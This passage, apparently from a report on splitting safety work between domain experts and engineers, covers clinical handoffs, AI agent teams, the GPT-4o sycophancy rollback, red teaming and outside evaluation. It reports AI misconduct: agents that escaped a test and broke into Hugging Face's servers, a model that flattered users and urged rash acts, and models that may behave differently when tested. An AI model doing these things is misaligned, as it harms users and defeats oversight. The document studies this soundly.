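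In many AI systems the machine checks first. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other group saw marks on the images and believed they were double-checking the work of a robot arm, which was staged to look as if it were photographing boards with a webcam. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images, but later left five defects unmarked. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while those who followed the robot found 3.3.

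The two groups seemed equally diligent. The images were blurred until a student moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could measure how much each student had examined. Both groups uncovered nearly everything, took their time and said they had tried hard. The researchers suspect that students who worked after the robot looked without paying as much attention. If so, a hospital can't rule out the problem by checking its logs for whether a clinician opened the chart before approving an alert.

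The double check was still worth having. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects, so the robot and an average student together would catch about 94. Someone working alone would catch about 81 if they found 84% of all the defects, which was the rate for the five the robot missed.

These experiments apply best to two nurses reviewing the same alerts, or two engineers reviewing the same code, because both checkers could see the same faults. A clinician and an engineer mostly look for different faults, which may make them less likely to slacken, since earlier research cited in *Lean back or lean in?* found that people slacken more when their contributions are redundant. But this depends on whether they believe their contributions are redundant. A clinician who assumes that the engineers have already tested the model on patients like hers has the same reason to relax as the students did, even if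 no such test took place.

### Structured handoffs

The best-known study of handoffs took place in real hospitals. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, introduced a standard way for residents, who are doctors in specialist training, to hand patients over to each other. It ran in nine paediatric training programmes in the United States and Canada, with between 36 and 182 residents each, according to MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* (2014). The procedure is called I-PASS, after what each handoff should contain:

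- **I**llness severity
- **P**atient summary
- **A**ction list
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans
- **S**ynthesis by the receiver, who restates what they have heard

*Multicenter Quality Improvement Project Resulted in a 23% Reduction in Medical Errors* (Relias Media, 2015) reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (avoidable injuries from medical care) fell by 30%. Residents did not spend noticeably more time at the computer or less time with families.

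The I-PASS study is stronger evidence than a laboratory task because it measured harm to patients. But it compared each hospital before and after the change, without random assignment, so any other improvement in care during those years could be wrongly credited to I-PASS. Because the study covered nine hospitals, a coincidental improvement at one of them matters less, but care may have been improving across all of them for other reasons.

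The programme also included much more than a list of headings, such as observation of handoffs by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the procedure in use. *I-PASS reduces medical errors during patient handoffs* reports that the share of residents who said they had received handoff training rose from 60% to 99%. A hospital that only printed the list on a card might see little benefit.

Residents hand over patients constantly and share medical training, so if a colleague describes a feverish child without mentioning antibiotics, the receiver will probably ask about them. A nurse manager who receives a list of changes to a sepsis model can restate it perfectly without knowing what it leaves out. The contingency plan would transfer more easily to AI handoffs, because someone who knows nothing about the software can understand an instruction such as "If no alerts arrive for six hours, call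 this number." Such an instruction could have exposed Brigham's missing lead reminders much sooner.

Experts and engineers also need to know what to ask each other. *Expert Roles and Information Exchange During Discussion* (Stasser, 1995) starts from the finding that groups often fail to discuss information that only one member holds, and examines whether giving members expert roles would help. In a later experiment, described by its researchers on Social Science Space, one member of each group knew more than the rest about a fictional company. Groups discussed that person's unique information much more thoroughly when a majority knew beforehand who the expert was. Introducing the night nurse as "the person who knows when readings get typed in" may therefore help more than inviting her without explanation.

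### Naming a safety lead in a team of AI agents

Some of the most detailed evidence on naming an owner comes from teams of AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can write files, run code and send messages. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the job among eight coders. The researchers repeated most conditions about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

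One task was to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95% of septic patients and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so a program that stayed within budget could treat only 14 of the 100 test patients, although 28 had sepsis. No program could meet both goals, so the researchers measured which one each run compromised.

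Teams' programs generally missed more septic patients than single agents' programs did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only one point. The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team, and the table shows the results pooled across the five models.

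| Arrangement | Extra septic patients caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The last column shows a test of *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. Another model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often, and adjusting for that removed most of the gap between teams and single agents. The model that read the transcripts had access to the outcome of each run, which could have biased its findings, although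 it had to support each one with a quotation.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either, nor did requiring them to report concerns to the manager. The safety lead, by contrast, was a single coder with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any part of it. This fits the volunteer's dilemma, in which eight people willing to take responsibility can do worse than one. But the lead alone gave uneven results with two of the models, and only the lead and the document together worked reliably. The document seems to have worked differently, by making each coder more cautious.

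The evidence for this explanation was weaker in a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance readership against limiting misinformation. Teams again did worse on safety, and the lead and document together again helped most, but testing, noticing and fixing problems consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

These results suggest hypotheses about human teams. Language models learn from human writing and might reproduce a human habit, but they also learn to follow instructions closely, and an agent told to write one module may ignore the rest for that reason alone. Unlike people, agents have no careers to protect and work no night shifts. Cymek's human participants worked harder when they expected individual feedback, which gives some support to the idea that one person should answer for the whole system. But the physicians in Liu and Wu's experiment did no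 better when they had sole responsibility.

A bigger obstacle to copying the safety lead in a hospital is that the agents were identical, so any of them could understand and repair the whole program. A clinician or an engineer in that role could do only part of the work, and would need authority over the other's time to have similar power.

### Whom the public blames

Concern about who takes the blame may also influence which arrangement hospitals choose. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people read about a patient harmed by medical care. In the first, 299 people, nearly all from the UK, held the hospital most responsible when AI had acted alone, less when a physician and AI had worked together, and least when a physician had acted alone.

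The second experiment, with 602 people, compared three ways for physicians and AI to work together, described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*. In *autonomous* collaboration, the AI does the main task with limited oversight. In *sequential* collaboration, a physician reviews the AI's output. In *interactive* collaboration, the physician makes an independent assessment that takes the AI's output into account. Higher ratings in the table mean that people blamed the hospital more or were more likely to act against it.

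| Who made the decision | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaint | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Having a physician review the AI's finished work did not clearly reduce blame on the hospital. Having the physician work interactively with the AI reduced blame to about the level for a physician alone, although the effect on legal action could be due to chance. A separate experiment with 282 people, reported in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), also found that how a radiologist works with AI affects how people judge liability. It used a hypothetical malpractice case because most real ones settle out of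 court.

People's preference for an independent assessment may be sensible, given how students behaved when they followed a robot. But the readers were reacting to a description, so a hospital could get the same sympathy by describing its process as interactive, whether or not its physicians had time to think independently. All three questions were also about the hospital, so the answers don't show how people would divide blame between a physician and the engineers who built the model.

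### An experiment on the real question

Researchers could test the division between experts and engineers in a simulated hospital. Each team would have one clinician and one engineer, a sepsis model, a set of charts and a day to decide whether the model was fit to use. The researchers would plant some faults that a clinician could find alone, such as a label that doesn't match the illness, and some that an engineer could find alone, such as an input that would not be available in time on a real ward. Other faults would take both people, like the readings that nurses typed in two hours late. Chance would decide how each team worked:

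- **Separate lists.** Each person has a list of checks and answers only for those.
- **Joint responsibility.** Both answer for everything.
- **A named lead.** One person answers for the whole system, can give the other work to do and can refuse to release the model. The lead is the clinician in half of these teams and the engineer in the rest.

Half the teams in each group would also hold a structured handoff in which each person restates the other's findings. The main result would be the share of planted faults that a team found and correctly explained. The researchers would also have to count false reports, because a team could avoid missing any faults by objecting to everything.

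Cymek's results suggest that two people with joint responsibility would each leave checks to the other, while the night-shift example suggests that people with separate lists would never compare notes. People with joint responsibility might therefore miss more of the faults that one person can find, but find more of those that take two.

The experiment would be feasible. Suppose teams with separate lists found 40% of the faults that need both people, and teams with a lead found 60%. With one such fault per team, researchers would need about 95 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With six faults per team, they would need about 32 teams in each group, if a team's results on different faults are only weakly correlated (0.2). The three groups would then need 96 clinicians and 96 engineers in total.

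Researchers could test ways of dividing the work on AI agents before paying any clinicians. Srinivasan's team released its software, magelab, which can give each agent a different role and different tools. Researchers could let one agent see only the charts and another only the code, then discard arrangements that fail badly.

People who suspect that an experiment contains planted faults will look harder than they would at work, so some of the models should have no planted faults. A one-day session would also miss drift, staff turnover and unanswered emails. Studying those would require a longer trial in working hospitals.

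## AI laboratories: from a tester's finding to a release decision

AI laboratories, the companies that develop general-purpose models, regularly decide whether a new version is fit to release. A tester's warning must go through four steps to affect that decision: the laboratory chooses who will test the model, the testers turn what they notice into a finding that engineers can use, the engineers try to fix the fault, and somebody decides whether to release the model. In one unusually well-documented case, the people making the decision received a warning and still released the model.

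### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning excessively agreeable. It flattered users, but it also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

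OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, and engineers decide how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

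The new signal relied on the domain assumption that people approve of the answers that serve them best. This is fairly safe when someone asks for computer code, because bad code usually fails, but much less safe when someone asks whether a friend has betrayed them.

OpenAI had several ways to catch the problem before launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
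| Offline evaluations | Stored tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on expert testing | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on topics such as suicide and health | No warning reported |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

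The A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', was a poor check for sycophancy. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to test it, so a model that had learned to flatter people would do well on both. Sagan's warning about backups that share a weakness applies here, because adding more users to the test would have made OpenAI more confident without making sycophancy easier to detect.

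OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But none of this work had become part of the launch process. No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI had not asked its hands-on testers to look for it.

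OpenAI then had to decide whether some testers' doubts were reason enough to hold back an update with good scores. It launched the update, and later called this "the wrong call". Staff watched the early results for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. They changed its standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

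The company promised several changes:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good.
- It would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and improve its other evaluations.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
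- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI published this list a week after the launch, so it shows what the company intended but not whether it followed through. The first promise is also hard for outsiders to check, because if testers blocked a bad update, the public would see no new model, just as if there had been no update.

### Choosing the testers

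OpenAI describes the hands-on testers who thought the update felt wrong as experienced model designers who know the Model Spec thoroughly. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy. They were well placed to notice that the model had changed, but they were not clinicians, and a psychotherapist might have seen sooner why the change could hurt someone in distress.

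OpenAI says that using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice was much less common a year earlier and had not been a primary focus. As this use grew, OpenAI needed different experts to test its models. The company also reserved red teaming, by staff and outsiders, for its most advanced models and risky new kinds of product. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so under those rules an outside expert might never have seen it.

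Red teamers elsewhere often have little experience or authority. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming for generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been doing the work for less than a year. One described a government project in which six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers on the *blue team*, which defends and repairs the system. In another project, the red team was four part-time interns.

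Only one of the 17 took part as a domain expert. He specialized in risk and crisis management, and a government project had invited him to test its chatbot. He received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of them. The task used very little of his expertise, much like the farmers' data collection that Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call deskilling. It also could not reveal harms that the list's compilers had not thought of.

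Involving experts more fully does not guarantee that their advice will fit the product. Psychologists invited by one company in the study to help with a therapy chatbot recommended standard psychological questionnaires. Users often found these confusing or unsatisfactory when they came from an AI, and some lost patience with their length, so the company shortened them. The engineer who described this said the psychologists did not understand how generative AI works. That may be true, but a psychologist might reply that a shortened questionnaire no longer measures the same thing. Settling the question would take both of them, because the engineer can see where users give up and the psychologist can tell which questions the result depends on.

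Red teamers who work closely with a model's developers know how it was trained, and one participant told Ren and colleagues that this makes their attacks predictable and less creative. Outside red teamers are less likely to share the developers' assumptions but may need more help to test the system well.

Testers also need to know whom they are trying to protect. When Ren and colleagues asked, red teamers gave vague and varied answers, including teenagers, gullible people and a shopping platform's customers. Few had any research on users to guide them.

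### From an impression to a finding

A tester may honestly report that a model seems "slightly off", but that doesn't tell an engineer what to fix, and it gives a manager little to weigh against good scores. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, interprets the GPT-4o decision this way, arguing that researchers naturally trust measurements over feelings because they make progress by improving measurable results. Lambert adds that new models often behave oddly, and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them.

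That last point is the best defence of OpenAI's decision. If testers feel uneasy about most new models, their unease carries little information. Suppose that 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about seven of those 10. The value of their unease then depends on how often they feel it about the 90 sound updates:

| Sound updates that also make testers uneasy | Uneasy verdicts in total | Share that point to a real fault |
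|---|---|---|
| 18 of 90 | 25 | 28% |
| 45 of 90 | 52 | 13% |

In the first row, holding back every update that worries the testers would delay 18 sound updates to stop 7 faulty ones. That is worthwhile if releasing a faulty update does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as delaying a sound one. In the second row, it would have to do more than 6.4 times as much harm. Even the second threshold seems easy to meet when the delay is a few days and the fault affects people asking for help with their lives.

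These numbers are invented, but a laboratory could estimate its own. It could ask testers to record a verdict before they see any scores, then compare the verdicts with what happened after launch. This would take a long time, since OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. It would be quicker to mix deliberately spoiled versions with sound ones and see which the testers pick out.

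A tester's impression can also lead to a measurement. A tester who thinks a model has become too agreeable could write 100 messages in which a user describes an unwise plan, and send them to the old and new versions. If the old version endorsed 10 of the plans and the new one endorsed 25, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which plans are unwise and what counts as endorsing them, and an engineer has to run the comparison. An automated judge could do the scoring if experts keep checking it.

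This might have turned the testers' unease into a number that OpenAI's decision-makers would have taken seriously, but only if somebody had guessed that agreeableness was the problem. Testers who can't yet say what is wrong need time to look further, and they may not have it before the launch date.

### Finding faults and fixing them

Microsoft's AI red team only identifies risks and leaves the remedies to the product teams, which have the resources to develop them, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). By October 2024, the red team had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

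This arrangement gives testers less reason to overlook faults, since they don't have to repair them, and it leaves repairs to the product team, which knows its own software best. The disadvantage is an extra handoff. The red team may understand exactly why a fault is dangerous, but the product team decides how to repair it, usually while trying to finish the product.

Microsoft's red team reduces the risk of misunderstanding by recording the same five things about each finding: which system it tested, whom it was imitating, what it did, which weakness made this possible and what harm could follow. The team may imitate an ordinary user instead of an attacker, because ordinary users can also run into faults by accident. An engineer can use the description of the weakness to look for a repair, and a manager can use the description of the harm to decide how urgent the repair is.

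Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the harm and working back to what could cause it. The harm depends on how people use the model. The same language model is much more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction, although an engineer who tested only the model would get the same results in both cases. The red team also tests whole products, since a fault may lie in the software around a model, as it did in the Tempe car.

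Someone then has to make sure that each finding is dealt with. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that an organisation should track the problems its testers find, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes have not caused new problems. Without this, they say, red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They do not expect an organisation to fix everything, and accepting a risk can be reasonable. But unless the organisation records that decision and who made it, outsiders cannot tell an accepted risk from a finding that nobody considered. The paper draws on experience in computer security and does not measure how well its advice works.

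The interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest why findings are not acted on. Eleven participants said that red teaming began only after the software was built, and four said that it sometimes happened just before release. By then, acting on a serious finding is expensive and delays the launch. One red teamer said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the blue team should win, to avoid trouble later.

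Another tester worked on weather prediction software. His team showed that it could interfere with the software's core functions, and the defenders could not fix the weakness because it lay in the system's basic design. Managers at first liked some of the team's material and considered using it in advertising. Once they understood what it implied, they were furious and ordered the team to stop.

In these cases the testers found something important and explained it well enough to alarm people. Clearer reports would not have helped, and might have brought the order to stop sooner. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are cheaper. This should reduce resistance, but can't eliminate it where a company has decided how much to spend on safety. For example, an engineer at an online shopping company told them that the company would not be the least compliant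 in its industry, but "we'll aim to be the second least".

Like the other interview studies, this one can't show how common the problem is. The interviewers also heard about managers only from the people they managed, and a manager who told testers to stop might say that the testers had already proved their point. The accounts are still useful because companies are unlikely to publish such things about themselves.

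### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI in April 2025, the testers' doubts reached the people making the decision. This differs from the Mars Climate Orbiter, where the navigators' worries never got a proper answer, and from the amiodarone reminder, where nobody knew there was a problem. The outcome at OpenAI depended on how much weight the testers' judgement had and who had to justify themselves, so better communication would have changed little. OpenAI describes the question as whether to withhold the update based "only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", which suggests that the update would go ahead unless somebody made a strong case against it.

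Giving every tester a veto would solve this but block many sound updates. If ten testers each independently object to 5% of sound updates, at least one will object to about 40% of them. A laboratory that had to stop each time would soon look for testers who object less. A milder rule would let any tester pause a release until a named person has investigated the objection and answered it in writing. Most false alarms would then delay a release by a day or two, and the record would show who decided to go ahead.

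AI companies' published policies are often vague about how a tester's finding leads to a release decision. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the documents in which 12 AI companies explain how they will manage catastrophic risks, using 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Many of the documents used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it.

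The policies were especially weak on putting one senior person in charge of risk. Half or more of the companies scored zero on this, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 also scored zero on involving internal auditors. The authors found more room for quick improvement in governance than in any other area. A company that matched its competitors' best practice on every point would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%.

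Low scores do not prove that the companies make bad decisions. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies promise in the documents, and a company might have clear internal rules that it hasn't published. Conversely, a document can name a decision-maker whom everybody ignores. A better policy of this kind also might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. The documents concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified.

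Even a clear assignment of responsibility can lapse when a company reorganises. In August 2026, OpenAI split up the team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. OpenAI had already dissolved two other safety teams. The work may have moved elsewhere in the company with the people who did it, but testers still need to know who now receives worrying results, and someone needs to take over any agreement that depended on the old team.

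### What the companies leave out

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is unusually frank. Lambert, who criticises the release, calls the account one of the best descriptions of how a laboratory makes such decisions. But OpenAI writes "we decided" without naming the person or group who did. It does not report how many testers had doubts, what they wrote, or whether any argued against the launch. It also gives no figures from the A/B test and no estimate of how many users the update harmed.

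These omissions make it hard to choose between explanations. Lambert reports that some respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose and withdrew it only because users complained. Lambert thinks the sycophancy was an error in training and evaluation. OpenAI's own account supports this, but it does not include the records that could settle the question, such as the testers' notes and the minutes of the launch meeting.

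Microsoft's paper is limited in a different way, because members of the team it describes wrote it and chose which cases to include. The number of products tested measures how much work the team has done but not how much safer the products became. Measuring that would require the number of serious findings, the share that product teams fixed before release, and the share that reappeared afterwards.

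Companies have some good reasons to withhold such details. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive. For example, a full report on how testers got dangerous biological advice out of a model would also show others how to do it. But a company could also give these reasons to hide something embarrassing, and readers can't tell the difference without seeing the information.

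### Letting outsiders in

One solution is to show the information to independent evaluators, who then publish their conclusions without the sensitive details. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in how tests of AI can go wrong and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

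Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo, which does such testing itself and so has an interest in better access, gives three reasons why this is too late. The company may already have been using the model internally for a long time. The danger may depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. And the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

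Closer access creates a new handoff between the company's staff and the evaluators, and at OpenAI this led to a public dispute. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. METR's technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

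OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI did not publish specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

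The researchers gave different accounts of each case. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang's case concerned an executive's email, which OpenAI had let her use for recruiting. She said that she had asked the company to end her access but it hadn't, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

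In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". They say Korbak made every effort to follow the rules in place at the time.

The two sides therefore disagree about how clear the rules were, as well as about whether anyone broke them. Neither has published the rules or the messages to METR, so an outsider can't judge who is right. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a firm general policy on confidential information without having decided how it applies to an evaluator it has invited in. Porter and colleagues' test of whether a task is reasonable is relevant, because a contact who has to be open with an evaluator and also protect secrets needs to know which duty comes first.

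The letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That would be useful whatever the truth about the dismissals. Before an investigation begins, the company and the evaluator could agree on what the contact may share freely, what needs approval, and who will approve it and how soon. Without such an agreement, employees are safest saying as little as possible, and the evaluator won't know what is missing.

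The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what evaluators could see. OpenAI continued the work, and on 16 November it announced agreements with METR and three other outside organisations, including Apollo Research and Transluce, which also studies AI behaviour. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to the group's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own evaluations, which could reveal that a test is missing, as the one for sycophancy was.

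Evaluators have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he said they would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

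This restriction matters for a fault like the one in GPT-4o, where the scores looked good and the only warning was the opinion of a few testers. An evaluator who had every test result but could not hear from those testers would probably have agreed with the decision to launch.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but says they do not fulfil Altman's promise. Nothing published shows whether the dismissals affected the terms. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers of its reports should at least be able to learn what its evaluators were not allowed to see.

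## Written rules, and whether they are followed

The dispute over the OpenAI dismissals depended partly on rules that outsiders have not seen. In health care, car making and banking, published documents divide the work between the people who build a system and the people who use it. In England, researchers have also counted how often hospitals can show they did their share of the work.

### England's paired safety standards

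The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other organisation that deploys the software. Both date from 2009, and the current versions came out in 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. The standards cover health software in general, and NHS England itself says they don't deal adequately with AI.

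Each side must appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a registered health professional with training in digital safety. Each also keeps a *hazard log*, which lists what could go wrong, how it could hurt a patient, what reduces the risk and how much risk remains. Each side uses the log and other evidence to write a *safety case*, an argument that the system is safe enough to use.

Suppose a company sells a hospital the sepsis alert from the night-shift example. If everyone did their part, the hazard of late readings would pass between them like this:

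1. The company's safety officer and engineers record that vital signs may reach the record late, so that the alert comes late and a septic patient waits for antibiotics.
2. The engineers reduce the risk where they can, for instance by showing nurses the time of the latest reading. They can't make anybody type sooner, so the log also states what the hospital has to do, which is to enter readings within 15 minutes.
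3. The company gives the hospital a report that summarises its safety case.
4. The hospital's safety officer starts a separate log for the hospital's own wards and asks whether staff can do what the company's log expects. The night nurses explain that they type readings in at the end of the round.
5. The hospital changes the routine, asks the company for a different design, or decides not to switch the alert on.
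6. After launch, the hospital reports incidents to the company, and both update their logs when the software or its use changes.

The fourth step turns a domain assumption into a question that a named person has to answer. The manufacturer can use one safety case for every customer, but each hospital needs its own because its nurses may work differently. The procedure still depends on somebody thinking of late readings.

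It also depends on the documents arriving in a usable form. The buying rules in NHS England's *Clinical Safety* require a supplier's documents to allow the hospital to make "an informed risk assessment", and the log to follow each hazard from detection to monitoring. DCB0129 itself only requires manufacturers to "make available" their safety case reports. According to Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), a consultancy's commentary, some manufacturers email every new version to their customers, while others leave hospitals to find out that an update is coming and ask for the paperwork. A hospital that misses an update will be relying on a safety case for an older version of the software.

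### How many hospitals can show the documents

No national body tracks compliance. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025. They asked how many systems each organisation used and how many had a safety case report from the manufacturer, the organisation, or both. Of the 204 that replied, 178 gave at least some figures, covering 14,747 systems. A product that ten hospitals use counts ten times because each hospital must assess it separately.

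| Safety case reports the organisation could show | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Its own only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organisations did not answer every question.

The first handoff, from manufacturer to hospital, seems to matter a great deal. Organisations had written their own report for about two-thirds of the systems for which they had the manufacturer's report, but for only about 6% of the others. Hospitals may find it hard to assess a product without the manufacturer's account of the hazards, or careful hospitals may both obtain that report and write their own. The hospital's report can also be the missing one. James Paget University Hospitals had only the manufacturer's report for 29 systems and only its own for one.

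A missing document does not prove that nobody assessed the risk. One organisation told the researchers that suppliers should provide their reports by default but that it did not record them. Others said they reviewed older systems only after a serious incident or during an upgrade. A council of safety officers has argued that systems with years of trouble-free use probably carry less risk. Oskrochi and colleagues reply with cases such as QRISK2, a calculator of heart disease risk. Errors in how one record system translated medical codes gave wrong scores from 2009 to 2016 and affected more than 260,000 people. Like Brigham's thyroid reminder, the calculator could seem trouble-free because nobody had noticed the errors.

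The count may also understate the problem. Some hospitals reported only three systems and others more than 1,000, which suggests they interpreted the standards' scope differently. The study did not assess the quality of the reports, and Oskrochi and colleagues say some organisations fill in a template or adopt another hospital's safety case unchanged. Two of the researchers have businesses that provide clinical safety services, so they would benefit if hospitals took the standards more seriously. The figures cover all kinds of health software and don't show whether the standards are followed more or less often for AI.

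### Why the duty goes undone

A follow-up analysis, BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026), reports that NHS trusts, which run the hospitals, had an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent safety officers each. The first study found an average of 107 systems per trust, so each full-time officer would have about 80 systems and fewer than three working days a year for each one. The actual time may be even less, because most officers do the work alongside another job. When asked how many full-time officers it had, Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025) replied that the task was "a small part of multiple peoples' roles".

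Eleven organisations gave the job to a senior leader, such as the chief nurse. A chief nurse has the authority to stop a launch, which a junior officer may lack, but has little time to read hazard logs. Officers typically qualify after nine to 12 hours of training. Many officers have a duty without the support to carry it out, judged by the test Porter and colleagues propose for whether a task is fair.

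Enforcement is weak as well. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, examined prescribing software in *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026). It found no national oversight of whether manufacturers or hospitals complied with either standard. Manufacturers assess themselves and hospitals have to check those assessments, but some hospitals lack the skills to do it. HSSIB recommended that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, include the hospital standard in its assessments.

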